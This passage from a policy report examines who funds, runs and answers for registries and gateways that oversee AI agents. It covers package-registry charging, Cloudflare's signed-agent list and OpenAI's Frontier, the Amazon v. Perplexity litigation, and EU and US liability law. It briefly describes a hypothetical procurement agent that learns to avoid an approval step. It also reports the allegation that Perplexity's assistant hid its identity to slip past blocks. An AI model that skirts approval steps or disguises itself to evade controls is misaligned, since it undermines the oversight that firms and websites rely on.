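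CISA still sponsors the programme, and MITRE still runs it and holds the CVE trademark (MITRE, *Contacting the CVE Program*), so the new foundation cannot simply take over the name. In June 2026 a planned amendment to the annual US defence bill would have written CISA's role into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). A law would make the programme harder to abandon by accident, but it would also tie an international catalogue more closely to one government. Officials warned in August that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

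CISA has meanwhile turned to the quality of the records, whose number is growing rapidly. Starks (2026) reported in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that experts were sceptical of the agency's September plan, partly because it had not released the baseline measurements that would show whether the records were improving.

### Package registries begin to charge

Developers of most modern software download packages from public registries, usually for free. In September 2025, eight organisations that run or support these registries published a joint statement, Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025). They said a few organisations paid most of the bills while the great majority of large users contributed nothing. They proposed funding partnerships, paid tiers for heavy users and extra services to sell to companies.

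AI has made the problem worse. Downloads are growing by 30–50% a year, mostly because of coding agents, while funding stays flat, according to OpenSSF's *Sustainable Package Registries* (2026). At those rates, the money per download would fall by 54–70% in three years. Many registries have teams of only two or three people, who must also deal with malicious packages. Registries and their users had found 1.8 million of these by September 2026, more than in all of 2025.

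Sigstore, a service closer to agent oversight, has grown even faster. It runs a free public log of software signatures, and OpenSSF reported that the number of separate identities using it each month rose from 5–6 million in January 2025 to 14–15 million in September. An agent registry could face similar growth without warning, because one firm can create thousands of agents in an afternoon.

In September 2026, companies including Google, IBM and Microsoft signed a pledge to support the registries and said they intended to take part as paying customers (Woollacott, 2026, *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries*). The pledge is encouraging, but some registries had already started to charge.

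The Eclipse Foundation, a nonprofit in Brussels, runs Open VSX, a registry of add-ons for code editors. In April 2026 the foundation began selling a managed service with a promised uptime of 99.95%, priced by how many requests a customer makes per second. AWS, Google and Cursor were the first customers, and individual developers still pay nothing, according to *Eclipse Foundation Launches Open VSX Managed Registry* (Loungou, 2026). Customers receive credits if Open VSX misses its uptime target, which gives the foundation a better incentive to keep the service running than it would have if the service were free. But the credits refund only part of the fee and don't cover business a customer loses during an outage.

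Packagist has chosen sponsorship for now. Its commercial sister product had been covering more than half of its costs, so in July 2026 Packagist began offering three sponsorship tiers, from €2,500 to €8,000 a month. It eventually wants every major beneficiary to pay a subscription.

Sonatype, the company that runs the Maven Central registry for Java software, has gone furthest. Its *From Abuse to Alignment* reports that 1% of internet addresses accounted for 83% of the registry's use. Sonatype now temporarily blocks the heaviest downloaders, for up to 30 days if they don't change their habits (Sonatype, *429 Too Many Requests and Maven Central consumption limits*). Since 1 October 2026 the company has also required a paid subscription from anyone who publishes software that supports a commercial product, and from other publishers who exceed the free limits without an exemption.

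Setting the price has been difficult. Sonatype delayed enforcing the publishing limits after publishers objected. In *An Update on Maven Central Publisher Pro* (2026), it conceded that the number and size of a publisher's files are a poor guide to what the registry is worth to that publisher. Sonatype also worried that high prices would scatter Java software across thousands of separate registries.

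At least one publisher is preparing to leave. Codename One, which makes tools for building mobile apps, was using 2.12 gigabytes against a guideline of 80 megabytes, and decided to serve the files itself rather than pass the bill on to its users. That is a good result if it was wasting shared storage, but a similar departure from a registry of agents would be worse, because a bank would then have to find and trust another source.

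### Comparing the sources of money

| Source | Stability | Whom the operator depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors and donors, as at Let's Encrypt | Each can leave, but they seldom all leave together | The largest sponsors |
| One government, as at CVE | Can be generous, but one decision can end it | An agency and the politicians who set its budget |
| User fees, as at Open VSX | Steady while customers need the service | Customers who pay, more than people who don't |
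| A levy on heavy users, as at Maven Central | Grows with use, but comes from few payers | The heaviest users, if they can leave |

Suppose an operator needs $8 million a year and its payers contribute equally. It would lose $8,000 a year if one of 1,000 customers left, $400,000 if one of 20 sponsors left, and $1.6 million if one of five heavy users left. If a single government were the only payer, its departure would take away the full $8 million. The number of payers therefore matters as much as what kind they are, and an operator with 1,000 small sponsors may be safer than one with three large customers.

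Seldo (2026), in *Nobody pays for open source. We can force them to*, argues that 30 years of voluntary funding schemes have failed, and that registries should charge companies and pass a share to the people who write the software. Let's Encrypt, however, has run on voluntary money for ten years. But its budget is tiny for its size, and its sponsors have no reason to fear it. Sponsors might give less to a service that could revoke their own agents, so the case for compulsory payments is stronger for agent oversight than for certificates.

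A levy set by a published formula gives the payer less influence than a sponsorship does. Suppose every seller of agents pays 20 cents a year for each registered agent. A seller with ten million agents owes $2 million whether or not it likes the operator's decisions. It can still threaten to leave, but only if banks would accept its agents without registration. Once banks require registration, the operator could raise the levy and no seller could refuse to pay.

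### Paying for an agent registry

The easiest way to fund an agent registry would be to charge the firms that register agents, as commercial certificate authorities charge websites. But the operator would then have the same conflict of interest as those authorities, because it would lose income whenever it removed a customer's agents. The banks and suppliers that check agents' identities want bad agents removed, so they should pay a substantial share of the registry's costs.

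The operator should charge those who verify agents a flat subscription instead of a fee per check. At 5p a check, a shop might sensibly decide not to verify an agent that was buying a £2 notebook. The revocation list should be free to copy, so that nobody has a financial reason to use an outdated copy.

Publishing lists would also cost less than answering queries. If agents made 100 million payments a day and banks checked each one, the operator would have to answer 100 million queries and would learn whom the furniture maker was paying. If 10,000 banks and gateways downloaded a list every five minutes instead, the operator would serve 2.88 million downloads a day and learn nothing about individual payments. A revoked agent might keep working for up to five more minutes, which is usually acceptable for a timber invoice. A bank could still make a live query before releasing an unusually large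 payment.

With signed lists, a gateway could keep using the last one for an hour after the service went down, then hold payments until a new one arrived, instead of having to fail open or closed immediately. A short outage would not disrupt payments, and an attacker who took the service offline would gain at most an hour for an agent not yet on the list.

Sonatype applies its usage limits according to where traffic enters the network, so, as it acknowledges, unrelated customers of one cloud company can look like a single heavy user. If an agent registry did the same, the furniture maker's purchasing could stop because another customer of its cloud provider had made too many requests. The registry should instead count use by customer account, and it should never block access to the revocation list over an unpaid bill.

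The registry should also hold enough cash to run for a year without its largest payer. With an $8 million budget and a rule capping each payer at a tenth of it, that reserve would be $800,000. The registry would then have a year to find other funding if that payer left, whereas CVE's users had about a day in April 2025.

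## What happens when a company with its own agents or customers runs the gate?

An agent registry that keeps a year's funding in reserve needs someone to provide that money at the start. Large technology companies can provide it most easily, and several already run gates for AI agents. They have advantages over a foundation, but they may also sell agents that compete with the ones they screen, or depend on customers who want to keep some agents out.

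### What companies do well

Companies like Cloudflare already have engineers who watch a worldwide network day and night, a team that a new nonprofit would take years to build. A company that runs a service can also repair it for every customer at once, while a foundation that only publishes code has to wait for each user to install the repair. Some websites still hadn't fixed the Heartbleed bug two months after it was disclosed. But a company's mistake can also reach every customer at once, as in Cloudflare's outage of November 2025.

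A company can also fund oversight by selling it, because firms want to know what their agents are doing. Stanley cites a late-2025 report by LangChain in which 89% of organisations with agents in regular use had some way of observing them, and 62% had detailed tracing. LangChain sells such tools, so its figures may be a little high. Paying customers also know whom to hold responsible. When Ingress NGINX ran short of maintainers, nobody had a duty to find more, but a firm with a contract can demand a repair or stop paying.

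These arguments are most convincing when a firm buys control over its own agents. If the furniture maker pays a vendor to cap its purchasing agent's spending at £5,000, both want the cap to hold. Their interests start to differ if the vendor also made the agent.

### OpenAI evaluates and polices its own agents

OpenAI uses Frontier to oversee its competitors' agents as well as its own. Stanley praises OpenAI for giving each agent its own identity and limited permissions by default, but argues that a company has less reason to publicise bad test results for a product it sells. The company can choose what to measure, so it doesn't need to falsify anything.

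Suppose the furniture maker tries two purchasing agents on 1,000 invoices each. OpenAI's agent refers 20 invoices to a person and pays six wrongly, while a competitor's refers 100 and pays one wrongly. If Frontier ranked agents by the share of work they finished without help, OpenAI's would rank higher, with 98% against 90%. But if each referral takes £5 of staff time and each wrong payment costs £400, OpenAI's agent costs the firm £2,500 and the competitor's £900.

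Policing involves similar judgements. Stanley imagines a procurement agent that learns from experience that one approval step causes delays and gradually starts to avoid it, without exceeding its permissions. Somebody has to decide whether that is a fault or an improvement, and OpenAI would find it easier to call it an improvement if the agent were its own.

OpenAI can also learn from Frontier which competing agents its customers use and where those agents fail. Developers can use records of the agents' work to improve agents, so Stanley advises customers to ask who owns the records and whether the vendor may use them for its own products.

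Frontier may also be able to monitor OpenAI's models more closely than other companies' models. Signs of trouble can appear in a model's internal activity before they appear in its behaviour, and OpenAI can examine that activity only in its own models. A customer who wants the earliest warning would have a reason to buy OpenAI's agents. Competitors are partly responsible for this advantage, since they could share a risk score for each task without revealing how their models work.

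Stanley describes incentives but reports no case in which Frontier favoured OpenAI's agents. A customer as large as Uber can run its own comparison, but a forty-person furniture maker would probably trust OpenAI's. The furniture maker could protect itself cheaply by choosing its metrics before the trial and keeping a separate log that OpenAI cannot alter.

### How Cloudflare verifies agents

A browser or agent normally sends a website a text label, called a user-agent string, that names the software making the request. Anyone can copy the label, so a hostile program can use ChatGPT's. Under Cloudflare's alternative, Web Bot Auth, the agent signs each request. The signed text includes an expiry time and the name of the site the agent is visiting, so a copied request won't work on another site or after it expires. The request also gives the address on the operator's website where Cloudflare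 can find the public key. After checking the signature, Cloudflare looks for the operator on its list of recognised agents and applies the website owner's rule.

A valid signature proves which operator sent the request, but not that a customer authorised the purchase or that the agent will behave well.

When Cloudflare introduced its list of signed agents in August 2025, critics objected that agents would need one company's approval to use much of the web. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that current rules give platforms and cloud security providers "practically unlimited discretion" to block agents. *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web* (Chaffer) warns that if agents depend on a few central registries, they can act only on those registries' terms.

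Cloudflare replies that the signing method is an open proposal and that website owners decide which agents to admit. In October 2025 it also proposed a common format for lists of agents, so that anyone could publish a list and websites could choose which lists to use.

This answer is convincing about the signatures, which any website can check without Cloudflare's help, but less so about the list. Few shop owners will write a rule for a start-up's agent they have never heard of, so most will rely on Cloudflare's classification. Cloudflare also sells tools for running agents, so it has a commercial interest in whose agents get through. Competing lists would reduce its power, but only if websites used them.

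Websites still need some way to recognise agents. Chaffer cites a Cloudflare report that the AI company Perplexity had used "stealth" techniques to get past blocks on bots, though Perplexity disputed the finding. A similar accusation led to the best-known lawsuit over agents' access to websites.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store, and it repeated this afterwards. Perplexity chose not to send a label that would have identified the assistant and let Amazon block it.

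Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. It accused Perplexity of disguising the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser, exposing customers' data to criminals, and creating false ad views that Amazon had to filter out. In its public statement, Amazon argued that shopping agents should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants.

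Perplexity answered that the assistant works for the customer. It accused Amazon of rejecting people's "right to hire labor", according to Payments Dive. In a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), it claimed that users' login details stayed on their own devices and that Amazon cared more about showing users ads.

Amazon has a motive to exclude agents. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* that platforms earn money by controlling what people see, and that an agent can skip the advertisements and take over the customer relationship. Suppose a shop earns £2 from selling a lamp and another £1 from advertisements the buyer sees along the way. If an agent buys the lamp instead, the shop loses a third of its income from the sale, however honest and secure the agent is. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Rufus,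 and has tested a feature that buys from other companies' websites, according to PPC Land.

In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (a temporary order) against Perplexity, after indicating that the case was close. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order and then cancelled it on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The decision depended on who "accessed" Amazon's computers. Amazon argued that Perplexity did, because Perplexity's servers directed the assistant. The judges decided that the user did, using the assistant as a tool, because Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals.

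Amazon's evidence of harm did not convince the judges either. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's. But the ruling is narrow. The Ninth Circuit said it was not creating a new legal regime for agents, and Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Comet's assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The appeal did not decide whether Amazon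 can enforce its terms against Perplexity.

The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Meta's assistant, Muse. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could not see passwords or payment details, which go into secure storage. Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents as well, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

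Amazon is right that agents should identify themselves, since a shop can't investigate a fraudulent order if it doesn't know what placed it. But Perplexity had a practical reason not to identify its agent, because Amazon would have used that information to block every purchase the agent tried to make. Chaffer suggests a compromise in which agents must carry credentials that work across many sites and that the platforms don't control. This would stop Amazon from deciding which agents count as legitimate, although it could still decide whether to let them in.

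### What happened when the advertising industry policed itself

The history of ad blocking shows what can happen when an industry writes its own rules and one of its largest members enforces them. Early ad blockers relied on public lists of what to block. Volunteers maintained the most important list, EasyList, and anyone who disagreed with a decision could copy and change it.

In 2017 the Coalition for Better Ads, whose founders included Google, advertising trade associations and publishers, used consumer surveys to set criteria for unacceptable ads. It left enforcement to its members. By 2019 Google's Chrome browser was filtering ads that broke the rules, even for people who had never installed an ad blocker.

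*Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026), drawing on earlier research, reports that the Coalition had no independent review and no formal way to challenge its decisions. Consumer groups and the volunteers behind the blocking lists had no formal representation. Google, the largest seller of the advertising in question, therefore gained much of the power to decide what was acceptable.

The Coalition probably improved the web for many people, since Chrome's users avoided some of the most annoying advertisements without doing anything. The volunteers' system also had faults. About 90% of EasyList's rules for blocking downloads went unused in typical browsing, and mistakes could last for months. But a user who wanted the Coalition to adopt stricter criteria had no one to ask.

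Google later limited what ad blockers could do in Chrome. Under a redesign announced in 2019, extensions had to give Chrome a limited set of rules in advance and could no longer examine and block each request as it happened. Google said the change would improve security and speed, and the old system did give malicious extensions broad powers. Developers disagree about how much the change weakened ad blocking, but anyone who wanted the old powers had to switch to another browser, such as Firefox.

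Gamba and colleagues see a similar risk in the Agentic AI Foundation, whose board has no seats for user organisations. Unlike Google with Chrome, the foundation cannot push a change to everyone's software, so the comparison is inexact. The comparison with Google better fits a company such as OpenAI or Cloudflare, which could both write the criteria for agents and enforce them.

### Should users have a right to send an agent?

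Pattison and colleagues argue that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an authenticated agent. They say the agent needs no permission of its own because it only exercises the user's existing right. A site could still restrict agents to prevent a concrete harm, but only by the least restrictive method that works. Agents would have to identify themselves, and sites would have to disclose how they treat agents.

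The economists Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas support a similar right under four conditions (described in Rinehart, *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*, 2026). The agent must use the customer's own browser and login, act only at the customer's direction, identify itself, and collect no more data than the transaction needs. Comet's assistant would have failed the identification condition.

Supporters of this right see agents as a way to reduce the power of large platforms. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes agents that users control from agents that serve a platform's interests. A user's agent could compare prices across several shops, while a platform's agent might favour products whose sellers paid for promotion. If platforms can exclude every agent but their own, customers may be unable to use one they control.

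Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, defends sites' freedom to refuse agents. He argues that a right to delegate would override private contracts and could force companies to rebuild their systems before anyone had settled the standards. He also rejects the comparison with a human personal shopper, because one agent can run as thousands of copies at once, and adds that travel agents have legal duties to their clients.

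He also points out that companies are trying different approaches. eBay bans agents that buy on a user's behalf, while Shopify requires a person to review the purchase. Google developed a shopping protocol with retailers including Target and Walmart. A legal right introduced now might end these experiments before anyone knows which works best.

Some rights belong only to the person who holds them, which weakens the argument from delegation. A gym member can't send a friend in their place, and a shop might offer its website on similar terms. But Rinehart's worry about scale is a better reason to limit how fast agents browse than to ban them. If a keen shopper opens 60 pages an hour, a site could limit each customer's agent to the same rate.

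A refusal also matters more when there are fewer alternatives. If one timber merchant rejects the furniture maker's agent, the agent can order from another. A seller on Amazon may lose far more if Amazon blocks customers' agents that would have found the seller's products. A right to delegate is therefore easier to justify against a company that is hard to avoid than against an ordinary shop, which may reasonably want to deal only with people.

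### How to tell security from favouritism

A company that screens agents should publish its criteria before it applies them, in enough detail for an outsider to predict most decisions. "Agents must sign their requests and must not store passwords" is specific enough, but "agents must provide a good customer experience" is too vague. The company can withhold a few details that would help attackers, such as the exact signs of fraud it looks for, as long as an independent auditor can see them.

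Refusal statistics are useful, but overall rates can mislead. In the invented example below, a gatekeeper refuses 2% of requests from its own agents and 8% of those from competitors' agents, although it treats equally risky requests the same.

| Source of the requests | Low-risk requests refused | High-risk requests refused | All requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper's own agents | 90 of 9,000 (1%) | 110 of 1,000 (11%) | 200 of 10,000 (2%) |
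| Competitors' agents | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 770 of 7,000 (11%) | 800 of 10,000 (8%) |

The competitors' agents do worse only because more of their requests are labelled high-risk. The gatekeeper might have labelled them that way because they came from competitors, and a reader could not tell this from the table.

An equal-treatment test can help show whether a gatekeeper favors its own agents. An independent tester sends pairs of requests for the same purchase, at the same speed, from customers with similar histories, so that only the agent's maker differs. If the gatekeeper refused 20 of 1,000 requests from its own agent and 50 of 1,000 from a competitor's, the difference would probably not be due to chance. The tester should also compare prices, delays and errors, because Pattison and colleagues warn that platforms can secretly degrade an agent's access without blocking it.

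For Frontier, the tester could give two companies' agents the same tasks and check whether the platform reported the same faults in both. For Cloudflare, it could compare how long similar operators waited to join the list. Frontier's owner and Cloudflare would have to allow these tests, since their security systems might otherwise treat the tester as an attacker.

A gatekeeper with a real security concern should also be able to say what change would end a block. Amazon's complaints about Muse suggest two such changes. Meta could make the agent identify itself, and it could prove that the agent cannot read customers' passwords. But Amazon also claims the right to refuse any agent, however secure. If Meta made both changes and Amazon still blocked Muse, Amazon would have to defend the block as a business decision.

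## Who answers when an overseer fails or blocks the wrong agent?

Perplexity could afford to fight Amazon in court over its shopping assistant. A six-person firm whose agent's identity was revoked by mistake probably couldn't afford to go to court, and nor could a small firm that paid a thief because a gateway missed the fraud.

An overseer can err by stopping a legitimate action or by letting a harmful one through. Stricter checks usually let fewer harmful actions through but stop more legitimate ones, so an overseer that is liable for only one error will tend to commit the other. Suppose a gateway earns 10 cents per payment and must refund every fraudulent payment it approves, but owes nothing for a wrongful refusal. Approving a €9,000 invoice would lose it money on average if the chance of fraud was above 1 in 90,000, so it would refuse nearly every new supplier. If it owed nothing for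 fraud either, it would earn the most by approving everything.

A fraud that the overseer approves is also easier to notice than a wrongful refusal. A firm knows when it has lost €9,000, but if its agent is turned away, it may see only that orders have fallen.

### One fraud, two mistakes

Suppose the furniture maker opens a second workshop in Dublin, where EU law applies. It buys varnish from a firm in Cork with six staff, whose agent takes orders and sends invoices. A thief registers a domain that differs from the varnish maker's by one letter and sends the workshop a €9,000 invoice payable to the thief's account. The gateway should refuse any account that isn't on the list of approved suppliers, but a software fault makes it skip that check, and the money goes out.

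The workshop reports the fraud to the registry of agent identities. An employee there misreads the report and revokes the real varnish maker's agent. For nine days other firms' gateways reject the agent's messages, and the varnish maker loses orders worth €1,500 a day, or €13,500 in total.

The remedies depend on who provides the gateway and the registry.

| Provider | The workshop's remedy for the fraud | The varnish maker's remedy for the revocation |
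|---|---|---|
| A foundation that publishes only the standard and code | The maintainers may repair the fault, but owe no money | None from the foundation, which cannot restore an identity in someone else's registry |
| A nonprofit that runs the service | A complaint to the operator, whose terms probably exclude compensation | A request to restore the identity, with an appeal only if the operator's rules allow one |
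| A company that sells the service | A claim under the contract, up to any limit on liability | A claim under its own contract, if it has one |

Business software contracts often limit the seller's liability to a year's fees. If the workshop pays €1,200 a year for the gateway, it might recover €1,200 of its €9,000 loss. The varnish maker could do worse if the registry is a company's product, because the company's customers may be the firms that check agents, not the firms that own them. Courts are generally reluctant to compensate purely financial losses when the claimant has no contract with the seller. If the registry had publicly given fraud as the reason, the varnish maker would have a better case because it could sue for defamation.

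The workshop may have its best chance of recovering the money from its bank. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the name on the account before a transfer, and a bank that skips the check may have to refund a payment that goes to the wrong account. If the bank gave a warning and the agent ignored it, the workshop would probably bear the loss and could not easily blame the agent. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

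American banks are already telling customers that they may have to pay when an AI agent causes a loss. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Wells Fargo holds customers responsible for what their agents do with their money, and Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) reports similar warnings from three other large banks. Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents'* that JPMorgan also blocks outside agents from customers' accounts because of security risks. JPMorgan therefore avoids some of the consequences of both errors, since customers may bear the loss if a harmful agent gets through and honest agents lose access when the bank blocks them.

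### Why open-source code comes without a warranty

NATS uses the Apache 2.0 licence, under which software comes "as is". Contributors are not liable for damage unless the law requires it or they have agreed in writing to accept liability. Other common open-source licences have similar terms.

Any number of strangers can use a contributor's work, so a volunteer who repairs one line of a gateway's code can't know whether it will guard €50 a day or €50 million. If a mistake in that line cost 10,000 firms €9,000 each, the total would be €90 million. Few people would contribute if they were liable for such losses, and no insurer could sensibly price the risk.

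The disclaimer leaves the risk with the companies that build on the code. Under the Apache licence, a company may sell a warranty with the software, but only in its own name, and it must protect the other contributors from any claims that result. So a gateway vendor can promise to compensate the Dublin workshop, but it can't make the volunteers pay. This is fair because the vendor has income, knows its customers and can test the code before selling it. It stops being fair when the vendor excludes its own liability too, because the workshop then carries the risk despite being the least able to reduce it.

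The law limits such exclusions. Dirk-Willem van Gulik wrote in *Update on EU Software Regulation*, for the Apache Software Foundation, that new EU laws override most "if it breaks you get the pieces" disclaimers. This applies more to companies that sell software than to foundations that give it away.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires of foundations

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security rules for hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU. It has a special category, the open-source software steward, for an organisation that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and plays a main role in keeping it viable. Individual volunteers are not stewards. European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) sets out a steward's duties:

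- It must write a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and covers how developers handle and report vulnerabilities.
- It must cooperate with the authorities and give them the policy if they make a reasoned request.
- It must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that it takes part in developing the software. It must also report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for development.

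Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the reporting deadlines. An organization that has to report a problem must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days of a repair or other protective measure becoming available, and the one on a severe incident is due within a month of the notification. Reports go to the EU's cybersecurity agency and a national response team. If the thief had deliberately exploited the gateway's fault, a foundation that helped develop the code would have to report it but would not have to compensate the workshop.

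These reporting rules took effect for manufacturers on 11 September 2026. The date for stewards is less clear, because the text set the earlier date for the article on manufacturers' reports but not for the article that extends it to stewards, which applies from December 2027. Foundations have adopted the earlier date anyway. In Eclipse Foundation's *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform feedback collection space*, a working group told its members to expect both sets of duties in September. LF Energy's *CRA Guidance for Linux Foundation Projects* says the Linux Foundation's legal entities act as stewards for the projects they host and file the reports for them. It adds that the CRA is not relevant to a project that publishes no software, so a foundation that hosts only a written standard for agents has none of these duties.

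Stewards cannot be fined under the CRA, according to the European Commission, while other offenders face up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The original exemption omitted the paragraph that sets these largest fines, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) added it. Authorities can still order a steward to correct its failings. The exemption makes sense for a small nonprofit, because a fine would take money from maintenance. It is harder to justify for an organisation as large as the Linux Foundation. The exemption covers only regulators' fines. Maris (2025), an analyst at the Open Source Initiative, thought companies using the code might still be able to sue a steward under national law, but wasn't certain.

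A company that sells the gateway has heavier duties. It must check the open-source components it uses and normally provide security support for at least five years. But Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's July guidance, the CRA covers software that users install or otherwise operate themselves, and generally not software they only reach remotely. So the CRA covers a gateway that the workshop installs, but may not cover the same gateway rented over the internet. It does cover a remote service if an installed product needs that service to work and the product's manufacturer is responsible for it. It would usually not cover an independent agent registry.

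### What the Product Liability Directive would pay for

The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's version takes effect that day and covers apps and AI systems (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). National versions may differ, for example on the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time (Faegre Drinker, *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, 2026).

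The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product however the customer receives it, including as an online service. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds that software into a commercial product, the company, not the volunteers who wrote the software, can be liable for its defects. A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer and can't use a contract to escape a victim's claim, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

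Neither firm in the example would receive anything, because the directive compensates only individuals and does not cover purely financial losses. It would apply if the same faulty gateway let a household's agent delete the only copies of the family's photographs. The family could then claim the restoration cost from the gateway's seller, even if the fault began in free code.

It is unclear whether the directive covers registries. It covers online software, but it covers a service only if the service is part of a product and under the manufacturer's control. A hosted gateway that applies rules automatically looks like software, while a registry whose staff read complaints and decide which agents to revoke looks more like a service.

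### Where registries fit in NIS2 and the AI Act

NIS2, a 2022 EU directive, requires operators of important services to manage security risks and report significant incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours. It covers trust service providers (including certificate authorities), top-level domain registries and most DNS providers, whatever their size. It also covers many medium-sized and large companies that provide cloud services or manage other firms' security. Countries must allow fines for the most important operators of up to at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

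NIS2 doesn't name agent registries, so coverage depends on what else the operator does. GoDaddy provides DNS services and would be covered for those. A new company that sold website certificates to agents' owners would be covered as a trust service provider. A nonprofit that only kept a list of approved agents probably wouldn't be covered, even if every bank in Europe consulted it. The private certificates that the Agent Name Service uses to identify a version of an agent are harder to classify, because EU law defines trust services mostly around signatures, company seals and websites. That law also excludes closed systems that serve a fixed group of participants.

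Naming agent registries in the directive once enough firms depended on them would help prevent outages and break-ins. It would not help the varnish maker, because a secure registry can still revoke the wrong agent.

The EU AI Act leaves a similar gap. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the Act divides duties among providers of models, providers of AI systems and "deployers", who use the systems. For the fraudulent payment, these would be the model's developer, the seller of the purchasing agent and the Dublin workshop. The Act has no separate role for the registry or the gateway's operator. The operator would become a provider if its gateway were an AI system, for example if it used a model to judge whether an invoice looked false.

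Even then, most of the Act's strict duties apply only to high-risk systems, and lawmakers have postponed those duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Purchasing is not a listed high-risk use. If an agent is high-risk, a company that supplies a tool or service for it must agree in writing to give the agent's provider the information it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that software companies have sometimes shifted responsibility onto users who lacked practical control. That could happen to the Dublin workshop, which is the deployer but could not have seen that the gateway was skipping a check.

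### What US law offers instead

The United States has no general equivalent of these EU laws. Product liability is mostly state law, and state courts disagree about whether software is a product and usually refuse product claims for purely financial losses. Federal rules protect consumers from unauthorised electronic transfers, but generally not if the consumer gave someone else access to their account and hadn't told the bank to stop allowing it. It is unclear how well that rule fits AI agents. Lawyers expect agents' transactions to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

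The Federal Trade Commission can act against an overseer that lies about its checks. In 2014 TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle a complaint that it had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews of websites it certified. The payment was small and was made years after many of the reviews were due, and TRUSTe's reputation probably suffered more than its finances.

US law may protect an overseer that blocks the wrong agent. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields companies that provide tools for filtering objectionable material, and courts have applied it to security software. In 2019, in a case between the security companies Enigma and Malwarebytes, the Ninth Circuit ruled that the shield does not cover blocking a competitor's software for anticompetitive reasons. Nobody has tested whether an agent registry would qualify, but the ruling sensibly suggests that an overseer deserves more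 protection for an honest security mistake than for one that serves its own commercial interests.

### When rivals decide together whom to exclude

Competition law becomes more important when several companies share the decision. Suppose the five sellers of agents on the Agentic AI Foundation's board agreed to stop accepting a sixth seller's agents. They might have good evidence that those agents were dangerous, but they would also gain many of the sixth seller's customers. EU and US law both prohibit companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and in the US an injured firm can claim three times its loss.

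A nonprofit can also be liable. In the 1970s, volunteer officials of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, one of whom worked for a maker of boiler safety devices, arranged for a letter in the society's name suggesting that a competitor's device was unsafe. The US Supreme Court held the society liable in 1982, even though the officials had not acted for its benefit. A foundation that let companies' employees judge their competitors' agents would take a similar risk.

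Joint exclusion is not always illegal. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled that a buying cooperative had not automatically broken the law by expelling an office-supplies shop without notice or a hearing. The shop would have needed to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something that competitors needed. A registry that every bank consulted would come much closer to meeting that test than the cooperative did.

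A registry can reduce the risk by separating the investigation from the decision. An independent investigator could publish evidence that the sixth seller's agents had stolen passwords, and each company could then decide for itself whether to keep accepting them, as browser makers do with certificate authorities. The companies must decide separately in practice, so they shouldn't agree on an answer beforehand. The rules for listing agents should be public and apply to everyone, and nobody employed by a seller should rule on a competitor's case.

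If companies decide separately and only three of five drop the agents, customers of the other two remain exposed. A shared emergency suspension would protect everyone sooner, but an independent official should order it, and it should expire unless someone confirms it.

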